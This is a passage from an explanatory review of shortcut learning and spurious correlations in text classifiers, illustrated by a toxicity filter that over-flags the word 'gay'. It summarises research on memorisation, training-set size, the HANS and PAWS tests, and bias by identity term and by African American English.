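Duplicates are common in text collections as well. If many people repost the same insult, the copies add no new wording, but the filter's weights for the words in that insult change more in the first steps of training.

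### Memorisation in large models

The unique words in the ten-comment example gave the classifier spare capacity to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues studied such capacity directly by varying the size of their models. They used the photographs of blond and other hair, simulated data, and a task called Waterbirds, in which the model had to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird.

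With standard training, the size of the model made little difference to the worst group. On the hair task, worst-group error was above 50% at every size. The effect of size appeared when they used reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example so that all groups count equally in training:

| Task | Worst-group test error, best small model | Worst-group test error, large models |
|---|---|---|
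| Hair colour | 25.6% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% |

The large models fitted every training example, including those in the smallest groups, and had lower average test error than the small ones. On the hair task, the best small model misclassified 12.4% of the training examples in its worst group. It could not memorise the exceptions, so it had to learn a rule that worked for most of them.

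The simulation had 3,000 training points, 90% of them aligned. Each point consisted of 100 noisy measurements of the core feature and 100 of the spurious feature, and the core measurements had 100 times the variance of the spurious ones. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious measurements with pure noise, or kept them but made aligned and conflicting points equally common, large models did better than small ones in the worst group. Large models did worse there only when aligned points were common enough and the spurious feature was clear enough.

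Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorise. Among the ten comments with "gay" in the running example, a model that relies on the word has to memorise the two harmless ones. If the model could judge what a comment says about its target with only 70% accuracy, relying on that judgement would leave three to memorise, so the shortcut requires less memorisation. If five of the ten comments were harmless, the shortcut would leave five to memorise, and the model would instead rely on the core feature, which is what the comment says about its target.

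They prove a version of this argument for linear classifiers with many added noise features that allow memorisation. Under their conditions, a large enough model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group, while a model without the noise features can misclassify less than a quarter. The conditions are extreme, because the training set must contain at least 100 conflicting examples, and these can make up at most one in 2,001 of the total. The theorem therefore applies only to training sets with more than 200,000 examples, although the simulation shows the same effect with 3,000.

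The theory also explains why reweighting fails in large models. Once a model can fit every example, gradient descent converges toward the same smallest-norm solution whatever weight each example has in the loss. Removing aligned examples does change the solution, because a model that uses the core feature then has fewer of them to memorise.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this by subsampling, or randomly discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On the hair task, this left only 3.4% of the training data. A large model trained on that remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small model trained on all the data with reweighting. Average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. This comparison doesn't establish whether subsampling is practical when the whole dataset is small.

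### The same model on fewer examples

A model's size matters only relative to its training set. A linear filter with one weight per word can usually memorise the labels of 400 comments, but not those of a million.

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) calculate how this affects reliance on a spurious feature. Their models predict a number rather than a label. They measure reliance by combining the spurious part of one example with the core part of an unrelated one and checking whether the prediction still follows the first example's true value.

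An ordinary linear model with more examples than inputs passes this test, since its reliance on spurious inputs is zero on average. That changes if the model is trained with a penalty for large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting. Spreading weight over correlated inputs reduces the penalty, so the model gives some weight to spurious inputs too.

They then prove that a certain kind of very wide network behaves as if it had such a penalty, even when the developer sets none. In these networks the first layer is random and training adjusts only the second. The strength of the built-in penalty is proportional to

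number of inputs / number of training examples

so halving the training set doubles it. In one simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the built-in penalty was about 0.05. For linear models on similar simulated data, reliance on the spurious feature kept rising until the penalty reached about 1. Beyond some point, a stronger penalty reduces reliance again, but only because all predictions shrink towards zero.

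Bombari and Mondelli also show that tuning on held-out data can increase a model's reliance on the shortcut. In their linear setting, with enough examples per input, the penalty that gives the best in-distribution score lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. A developer who tries several penalties and keeps the one with the best held-out score will therefore choose a model that uses the shortcut. These results hold for simulated data of a particular form, and experiments on coloured digits and small photographs agreed with them.

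### Simplicity and availability

In text, the spurious feature is often easier to use than the core feature. A model can detect the word "gay" from a single input, but to recognise an insult it may have to work out who is talking about whom. The cases discussed so far did not have this difference, except that the spurious feature was less noisy in the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it points to the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a less predictive shortcut, which they made more available by giving it larger values in the input. They compared each trained model with the best possible classifier for the same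 data, since some use of the shortcut can be justified when the core feature is noisy.

Neural networks used the more available feature more than the best classifier did, and sometimes preferred it to the more predictive one. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias. Hermann and colleagues derive this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using several approximations. In their formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time outweighs a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's values are about 1.24 times as large as the core feature's. But the formula gives only the direction of the bias, which may be very small at that point.

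Nagarajan and colleagues proved that linear classifiers can rely heavily on spurious features, but linear models do well here because the data are different. Hermann and colleagues built each input from just two underlying features, so a linear model had no unique details it could use to memorise exceptions. A linear filter that uses thousands of words has many such details.

The effect also appeared in images. When a circle and a square predicted the label equally well, a standard image network relied more on whichever was larger. In pictures of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a network more accurate on birds shown against the wrong background.

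Availability also affects the order in which a model learns features. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove, for an idealised network, that the spurious feature dominates early training if

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where α is the share of aligned examples. The factor 2α − 1 is the same one that appears in the first step of gradient descent. With 90% aligned examples, the spurious feature has to be 1.25 times as strong as the core feature to dominate, and with 60% it has to be five times as strong. In a network trained on Waterbirds, the part of the output due to the background settled much sooner than the part due to the bird.

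*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) identifies conditions under which a shortcut's early lead lasts. XOR ("exclusive or") is a rule that depends on whether two inputs differ. The four texts from Schwartz and Stanovsky, in which "not" reverses "good" and "bad", have this structure, so no linear classifier over single words can label all four correctly.

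In LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The first two determine the label by the XOR rule, the third is a spurious feature that usually matches the label, and the others are random. They train a two-layer network on new examples at every step, so memorisation cannot explain the result.

Earlier work had shown that when there is no spurious feature, a network can learn the rule from a number of examples that grows only slightly faster than d. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this number is not enough when the spurious feature is present. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones.

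Both features grow at a similar rate early in training, but the spurious one has a large head start because a single input already predicts the label. Soon the network labels the aligned examples correctly and with confidence, so their loss is almost zero and they barely change the weights. The XOR rule would improve predictions on the conflicting examples, but there are too few of them to make it grow.

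The proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. In a real dataset the share is fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated that case with 100 inputs, and the network eventually learned the XOR rule if conflicting examples were common enough. It stored the rule largely in different units from the shortcut and did not unlearn the shortcut.

They also calculate how fast the rule grows in a simplified network with a single unit. If λ is the share of conflicting examples, the growth rate is

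2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This value is 0.40 when 10% of the examples conflict with the shortcut and 0.09 when 1% do. The rarer these exceptions are, the longer a developer would have to train before the model relies on the real rule as much as on the shortcut. Many would stop earlier because the average score already looks good.

### Evidence from text

The theorems in this section concern linear classifiers, two-layer networks or other idealised networks. The experiments that isolate one mechanism use images or simulated data. The evidence for text is less direct and does not fully match what the image experiments might suggest.

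Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, varied the size of image and text models, including BERT, under standard training. Increasing model size never reduced worst-group performance and sometimes improved it. On MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, larger pretrained models consistently did better. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose large models did worse only with reweighting. These findings give a developer who uses standard training no reason to choose a smaller language model in the hope of avoiding shortcuts.

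Larger models do not necessarily depend less on the shortcut, though. *AGRO*, a 2022 paper on finding groups of examples with high error, reports that larger and better pretrained models had higher accuracy on MultiNLI, both on average and in the worst group, but that the gap between the two accuracies stayed the same.

Availability has more direct support. Lovering and colleagues (2021) examined how easily a feature could be extracted from a language model's internal numbers before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports their finding that this extractability and the evidence in the fine-tuning data together predict how much the feature influences the fine-tuned model's decisions. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) describes the finding as a tendency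 to generalise from the more extractable features.

How available a feature is to a pretrained model depends partly on what the model learned before it saw the developer's dataset. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that pretraining a model to predict hidden words makes it less sensitive to spurious words later, and gives a theoretical explanation. The paper suggests that models trained from scratch are more likely to rely on one simple feature and ignore more reliable ones.

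*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) tested how much pretraining this takes. It compared the standard version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with new versions pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. The researchers fine-tuned each version on examples that fitted both a superficial rule and a grammatical one, then tested it on examples where the two rules disagreed. RoBERTa came to prefer grammatical rules, but only "eventually", in the words of the paper's full title. Some experiments also included a few fine-tuning examples that fitted only the grammatical rule. A small dataset may contain no such examples, and its labels then give the model no reason to prefer the intended rule.

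## Does a larger training set cure the problem?

Collecting more comments in the same way would leave the word "gay" just as strongly associated with toxicity, as the rejection model shows. A model trained on more comments might still treat the word differently, because a larger collection also contains more exceptions, such as non-toxic comments that include the word. Researchers have tested this by varying the number of training examples, the number or share of exceptions, or the amount of pretraining text.

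The total, the number of conflicting examples and their share cannot all vary independently. If the website in the running example grows its collection from 400 to 4,000 comments by the same method, the number of harmless comments with "gay" rises from 2 to about 20, but they are still a fifth of the comments with that word. If the operator instead adds only toxic comments with the word to the original 400, the total rises but the number of harmless ones stays at 2, so their share falls.

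### MNLI and HANS

Much of the evidence comes from MultiNLI, usually shortened to MNLI. It has 392,702 training pairs, nearly a thousand times as many as the website has comments. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. They counted the training pairs that support or contradict three versions of this shortcut:

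| The hypothesis consists of | Example where the shortcut fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| words from the premise, in any order | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

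Each row includes the pairs in the rows below it. The broadest version of the shortcut gives the right label for 89% of the pairs it applies to. The 261 exceptions are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they look, because in 133 of them the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can label those correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation and keep the first.

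To test for these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The premise and hypothesis share words in all 30,000 pairs, but the premise entails the hypothesis in only half of them, so a model that always predicts entailment scores 50%.

Four models trained on MNLI all did well on its own test set and labelled nearly all the entailed HANS pairs correctly. On the non-entailed half of HANS, their accuracy was below 10% in most categories. One of the four, BERT, was then among the strongest models available, yet it got 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Paid online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, with almost the same accuracy on both halves, so their mistakes did not follow the shortcut.

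A training set of nearly 400,000 pairs had therefore not prevented the shortcut. Adding 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, about 8% more data, largely prevented it. With them, BERT did very well on new HANS pairs, and its MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. But when the researchers left some templates out of the added data, BERT did not always improve on pairs from those templates. It scored 0% on entailed pairs with a passive premise. It seems to have replaced the old shortcut with a new one, probably because the added data still contained many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses.

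### One hundred runs on the same data

Random variation in training can affect a classifier's reliance on a shortcut more than many changes to the data do. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
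|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | about 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, reordered words, not entailed | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 19% | 66% |

On average, any two of the models agreed on 93.1% of the MNLI test pairs, so the standard test showed almost none of the differences between them. The standard deviation in the second row is 12 percentage points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points. A developer who trains one model on 10,000 texts and another on 100,000 could easily mistake random variation for an effect of training set size. Even an average of five runs has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

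According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues (2022) grouped the 100 models by whether one model's parameters can be gradually changed into another's without the loss rising much along the way. The result was essentially the same two groups as sorting by HANS score. Models that use word order and models that rely on overlap therefore sit in separate low-loss regions, and both regions fit MNLI about equally well.

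### Accuracy as the training set grows

The most direct evidence would be a curve of worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy against training-set size. Such curves are scarce for text, especially recent ones. The clearest is in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (Utama, Moosavi and colleagues, 2021), which fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on 16 to 512 examples per label.

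They presented each sentence pair as a text with a gap and read the label from the probabilities the model gave to words such as "yes", "maybe" and "no". This also works before any fine-tuning, so their curves start at zero examples. They tested each model on data from the same source and on pairs designed to make word overlap misleading:

| Training data | Same source, 0 examples | Same source, 512 per label | Misleading overlap, 0 examples | Misleading overlap, 512 per label |
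|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1 | 84.3 | 62.6 (HANS) | 54.8 (HANS) |
| SNLI | 49.7 | 88.1 | 64.7 | 50.1 |
| Quora question pairs | 35.4 | 82.1 | 51.8 | 29.6 |

The first two rows show accuracy in percent, and the third shows F1, which combines the share of true duplicates the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. In all three cases, more training data raised the ordinary score and lowered the other. On HANS pairs with reordered words, median accuracy reached 100% when the premise entailed the hypothesis and fell below 10% when it did not. The pattern persisted when Utama and colleagues changed the number of passes through the data, so they attribute it to the number of examples rather than to longer training.

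Judging by the MNLI counts, the exceptions may have been too rare to help. With 512 examples for each of three labels, the training set has 1,536 pairs. If it matched MNLI as a whole, about eight pairs would support the broadest overlap shortcut and only one would contradict it.

The decline probably does not continue indefinitely. In the same study, RoBERTa with an ordinary classification layer scored 52.6% on HANS after training on the 1,536 pairs. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) reports 77.1% for the same type of model trained on all of MNLI. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different training procedures, but it is consistent with accuracy that falls at first, as the model learns the shortcut, and rises only when the training set is large enough to contain hundreds of exceptions.

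HANS is an extreme test because the shortcut applies to every pair in it. On other text, more training examples often help. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) trained models on subsets of different sizes and tested them across 14 datasets. They note that improving in-distribution accuracy usually improves out-of-distribution accuracy by a comparable amount, so they asked whether models that need fewer examples to reach a given in-distribution accuracy also do better out of distribution. They found no general rule. For instance, fine-tuning with gap texts improved average out-of-distribution accuracy at a given in-distribution accuracy, but this advantage had disappeared by about 1,000 training examples for sentence pairs and 130 for film reviews.

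### Removing the exceptions

Tu and colleagues tested whether the conflicting examples in MNLI explain why pretrained models do better on HANS. They counted 727 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis, which is less than 0.2% of MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found only 261, presumably because the two papers define overlap differently.

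They ranked all the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those that had the most overlap. HANS accuracy fell steadily. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training set, accuracy was close to chance for most pretrained models and for a model without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs left HANS accuracy unchanged. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, pairs with high but incomplete overlap must have contributed to HANS accuracy along with the 727.

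The effect of a few examples is easier to isolate in a second task, deciding whether two questions from the Quora collection mean the same thing. Only about 250 of the collection's 364,000 training pairs use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. The corresponding test, PAWS, consists of pairs whose words overlap heavily, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

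| Training data for BERT | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Quora pairs only | 36.1% |
| Quora pairs and about 972,000 sentence pairs from other datasets | 45.9% |
| The same, minus 228 random Quora pairs | 44.3% |
| The same, minus 228 conflicting Quora pairs | 38.2% |

Adding nearly a million pairs raised accuracy by 9.8 points, and removing 228 conflicting pairs lowered it by 7.7 points. The extra data seem to have helped mainly by making the model learn better from exceptions in the original collection. Each score is an average over five runs, and the gap between the last two rows is much larger than the variation among runs.

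This is a reason to count conflicting examples rather than all texts. It fits the memorisation argument of Sagawa and colleagues, since a model that keeps the shortcut must memorise each exception. However, the model must also be able to extract the feature that the right rule needs. Aligned examples add nothing to what a model using the shortcut must memorise, and discarding most of them improved results for the worst group in the hair-colour experiment.

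The number of exceptions needed depends on how hard they are. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on HANS pairs, accuracy quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, it climbed slowly to around 90%, even with 11,990 training pairs. PAWS sentences are longer than HANS sentences (20.7 words on average, against 9.2) and grammatically more complex.

The share of conflicting examples matters too. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) varied the share of training questions that a model could answer by a shortcut from 0% to 90%. The higher the share, the worse the model did on questions that required comprehension. When the share exceeded 70%, one model answered a "when" question by finding any date, without checking whether it belonged to the right event. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) found that models needed fewer conflicting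 examples to give up easily learned shortcuts than harder ones. For some harder ones, such as matching words between question and passage, adjusting the share was not enough.

Adding very few conflicting examples can be harmful. In the artificial tasks in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020), accuracy often fell before rising as more of them were added. When these examples made up about 1% of the data or less, models tended to switch to a different shortcut, much as BERT did with the passive sentences. If the core feature almost never occurred without the spurious one, adding conflicting examples had no effect.

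### More pretraining in place of more labels

*Learning Which Features Matter*, which set grammatical rules against superficial ones, also measured how pretraining changes the number of exceptions a model needs. In one of the 20 artificial tasks, every sentence whose main verb ends in "-ing" also contains "the", and no other sentence does. The researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with exceptions to the superficial rule, which is 10, 30 or 100 exceptions in a set of 10,000.

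| Words used in pretraining | Exceptions per 10,000 at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no complete switch, even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| about 30 billion (the published RoBERTa) | about even with none |

Nearly all the models learned the grammatical rule when no superficial feature competed with it, though those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. Additional pretraining mainly changed which feature a model used when both fitted the labels. Even the published RoBERTa often followed the superficial rule when no training examples contradicted it. The result varied between features, as models rarely relied on sentence length but relied on capitalisation much more than on grammar.

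These tasks have perfectly clean rules, so the thresholds do not carry over directly to abusive comments. The trend also appears in ordinary datasets, though less consistently. Tu and colleagues compared BERT with a RoBERTa model that had the same design but was pretrained on ten times as much text. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 74.1% on HANS, but only from 36.1% to 42.6% on PAWS. Liu and colleagues found that, at a given in-distribution score, more pretraining on average improved out-of-distribution accuracy for sentence pairs and reviews but made no significant difference for questions about a passage.

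*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a much larger model, with 530 billion parameters, avoided most of the HANS errors without any fine-tuning after seeing a couple of solved examples in its input. The failures that McCoy and colleagues documented in 2019 therefore reflect the models of that time rather than a permanent limit of training on text.

### Which examples to keep

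If the composition of a training set matters more than its size, two equally large subsets of one collection should produce different models. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, using eight image datasets and two text datasets. A coreset is a small subset of a training set, chosen so that a model trained on it does nearly as well as one trained on the whole set.

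Their simplest experiment used random subsets of Waterbirds, where 95% of the pictures show the bird on its usual background. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. The share of birds on the unusual background was the same at every size, apart from chance, so a smaller training set can lower worst-group accuracy even when the proportions don't change, though it also contains fewer of these unusual pictures.

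The researchers then chose subsets by rule. One set of rules used each example's error, meaning how far a trained model's prediction was from the correct label. Another used distance from the nearest cluster centre in a pretrained model's internal representation. These are the worst-group accuracies for the two text datasets when the subsets contained 40% of the data:

| Rule for choosing the subset | CivilComments | MNLI |
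|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.4% | 60.5% |
| Random, with groups as equal as possible | 72.0% | 57.6% |
| Largest errors | 63.0% | 46.0% |
| Smallest errors | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| Sampled across the range of errors | 51.7% | 65.6% |
| Farthest from a cluster centre | 77.8% | 55.2% |
| Closest to a cluster centre | 79.3% | 58.3% |

With the same number of comments, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments ranged from 43.2% to 79.3%. Choosing the examples with the smallest errors is risky because a model that relies on a shortcut makes small errors on examples where the shortcut works, so this rule tends to discard the examples where the shortcut fails.

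Dharmasiri and colleagues conclude that choosing the examples with the largest errors generally helps the worst group, provided that the subset is large enough. With 40% subsets, however, random choice did much better on both text datasets. Equalising the group sizes didn't help on the text datasets either, although it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, an image dataset, from 58.2% to 83.3%. In very small subsets of two image datasets, taking the hardest examples from each group did no better than taking random ones, and often did worse, even with identical group sizes. The hardest examples include mislabelled and highly unusual ones, so a count of conflicting examples overstates their value if many of them are mislabelled or highly unusual.

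### More examples from one group

When a classifier is inaccurate on text by or about some group, people often respond by collecting more of that text. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. They used CivilComments and two collections of medical images, and divided each by attributes such as sex, ethnicity or date. Going from 0% to 100% made no difference to accuracy for some groups and raised it by up to about 14 points for others.

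They explain the difference by how far apart the model's internal representations of the groups are. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that examples of two groups, with the same label, fall into any given set of representations. If fine-tuning changes only the final layer, then two models trained on different mixtures satisfy

change in accuracy on a group ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

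If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mixture cannot alter accuracy on either group by more than 2 percentage points. The representations of comments from before and after 2017 were about as similar as those of two random halves of the collection, so balancing the years would achieve little. When the researchers trained the whole model instead of only the final layer, the mixture had a stronger effect, but groups with more distinct representations were still more sensitive to it.

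The total size of the training set and the number of examples from a group can also have separate effects. *Representation Matters* (2021) fitted formulas that predict the error on a group from both numbers, but the estimates were sometimes very uncertain. Alloula and colleagues ran into the same instability and fitted straight lines instead.

### What the website would gain from more comments

Labelling another 400 randomly chosen comments would give the website about ten more that contain "gay", of which two would be harmless. The filter would rely less on words that were predictive only by luck, but it could memorise the two new exceptions. If the operator instead searched for "gay" and labelled 400 comments that contain it, about 80 would be harmless, assuming the same rate. That is forty times as many new exceptions for the same labelling effort.

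Eighty varied exceptions might be enough for a pretrained model that can already recognise who is insulting whom. They could be too few if the harmless comments closely resemble toxic ones, as the two sentences in a PAWS pair do. If nearly all the exceptions came from one discussion about a film, the filter might learn that mentions of the film are harmless and keep flagging "gay" everywhere else. A much larger random sample could also supply enough exceptions, but at this rate the operator would have to label 16,000 comments to find 80.

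## How do shortcuts become bias against groups of people?

A filter that treats the word "gay" as evidence of abuse will remove some harmless comments, and many of these will be by or about gay people. This can happen even if the website's operator has never collected information about who its users are.

Whether such mistakes harm anyone depends on how the operator uses the filter's scores. Dixon and colleagues say a model has unintended bias if it performs worse on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others, and they distinguish this bias from the unfairness that may result. If the site deletes every comment with a high score, it becomes harder to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators read all comments before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments with "gay" appear sooner and other comments appear later. If the site publishes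 all the reviewed comments together, the same bias may not harm anyone.

### Identity terms

Dixon and colleagues compiled a list of 51 identity terms and compared how often they occurred in toxic comments and in all comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" was the most lopsided of the terms they report, but several others had the same problem:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
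|---|---|---|---|
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.7 |

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) counted 868 comments containing the word "gay" in the released data. Of these, 57.4% were labeled "toxic", compared with 9.6% of all held-out comments.

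To measure how this affects a model, Dixon and colleagues inserted the terms into sentence templates that are either harmless or toxic whichever term is used, such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …". This gave 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Since every term appears in the same sentences, differences in error between terms must come from the terms themselves.

They then compared each term's false-positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that the model wrongly flags, with the rate for all terms together, and added up the differences:

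Σ | FPR − FPR_t |

The total for the original model was 74.13. The total for a single model tested on about 50 terms could not exceed 50, so this figure probably adds up the ten training runs. If so, the false-positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points, and the false-negative rate (the share of toxic sentences the model missed) differed by about 7 points.

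They also tested whether the imbalance in the training data was responsible. Adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to balance the overrepresented terms, lowered the false-positive total to 52.94. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages left the total slightly above its original level, at 77.72. The two enlarged training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the choice of passages.

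### Dialect

A classifier can also disadvantage people who never mention a group. Many African Americans, and some other people, speak a dialect called African American English. For *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Sap, Card and colleagues entered harmless phrases in this dialect into Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service. The service gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95%, but gave "I saw him yesterday" 6%.

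They then trained classifiers on two collections of labelled tweets and compared errors by dialect, which they estimated from the words in each tweet. "White-aligned" means the wording is typical of mostly white areas.

| Collection and measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Not offensive, but classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
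| 99,996 tweets: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Not abusive, but classified as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Abusive, hateful or spam, but classified as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

In the first collection, the classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it wrongly flagged nearly half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect. Both can be true because 77% of this collection is labelled offensive, and the label correlates with the dialect. If 95% of a group's tweets are labelled offensive, a classifier that flags all of them is 95% accurate even though it is wrong about every harmless tweet. The last row shows the opposite error, with the second classifier much more likely to miss abuse, hate and spam in white-aligned English.

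Sap and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the first classifier on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, so race did not have to be guessed from their words. The classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simple word-based classifiers on five collections and applied them to 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly used African American English and 14.5 million by people who mostly used white-aligned English. Each row shows one of the labels:

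| How researchers chose the training tweets | Label | African American English | White-aligned English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hateful terms | sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Mostly the same search, labelled by activists | sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Dictionary of hate speech | offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Ten keywords and phrases | harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Random tweets plus tweets with hate terms | abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

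The bias comes partly from how the data was collected. Davidson and colleagues note that the dictionary search brought in too many tweets in African American English, because some of its search terms are common in that dialect and occur often on Twitter. A classifier can then learn to treat a harmless word typical of the dialect as a sign of offensiveness.

The annotators' labels also contribute to the bias. Sap and colleagues asked paid online workers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone, and collected five answers for each of 1,351 tweets. One set of workers saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of answers were "yes" when workers saw only the tweet, compared with 33.1% when they were told the dialect and 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's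 race.

The same tweets therefore received different labels depending on what annotators knew about the author. The experiment cannot show which labels were right, and some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as white. Choosing more expert annotators does not reliably remove the bias, since the classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged tweets in African American English as sexist about twice as often.

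### What an average conceals

Suppose a filter processes 10,000 comments. It is 96% accurate on 9,500 of them and 70% accurate on the 500 that mention a particular group. Its overall accuracy is

(9,500 × 0.96 + 500 × 0.70) / 10,000 = 94.7%

The 26-point gap lowers overall accuracy by only 1.3 points because the group accounts for 5% of the comments. Yet 150 of the 530 errors, or 28%, affect that group. Even if the filter got all 500 of the group's comments wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 91.2%.

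CivilComments reveals such gaps in real data. The *WILDS* (2020) benchmarks, which test models under changed conditions, include a version with 450,000 comments. Annotators marked which demographic identities each comment mentions, as *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) explains. The test splits the comments that mention each of eight identities into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups, and reports the lowest accuracy among them.

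In *WILDS*, a small pretrained language model with standard training reached 92.2% accuracy on average but 56.0% in the group where it did worst. A training method that focuses on the worst group raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. Results vary with the training procedure. The standard training reported by Bayat and colleagues had higher worst-group accuracy than that in *WILDS*, but lower average accuracy.

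*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which the classifier was least accurate on non-toxic comments that mention Black people. It got 44.0% of these right and wrongly flagged the other 56.0% as toxic. Its accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims was 60.1%.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* treats good worst-group accuracy as a sign that a model tends not to use identity as an indicator of toxicity. Poor worst-group accuracy is harder to interpret, because it can also occur when a group's comments are unusually ambiguous or badly labelled.

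### Biased labels and different base rates

A higher flagging rate for one group does not prove that a classifier is biased against it. The base rates of abuse may differ, because one group's tweets contain more of it or because abusers target one group more often. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of bias in a toxicity model: who uses the site, how annotators label its comments, and how researchers choose the comments to label.

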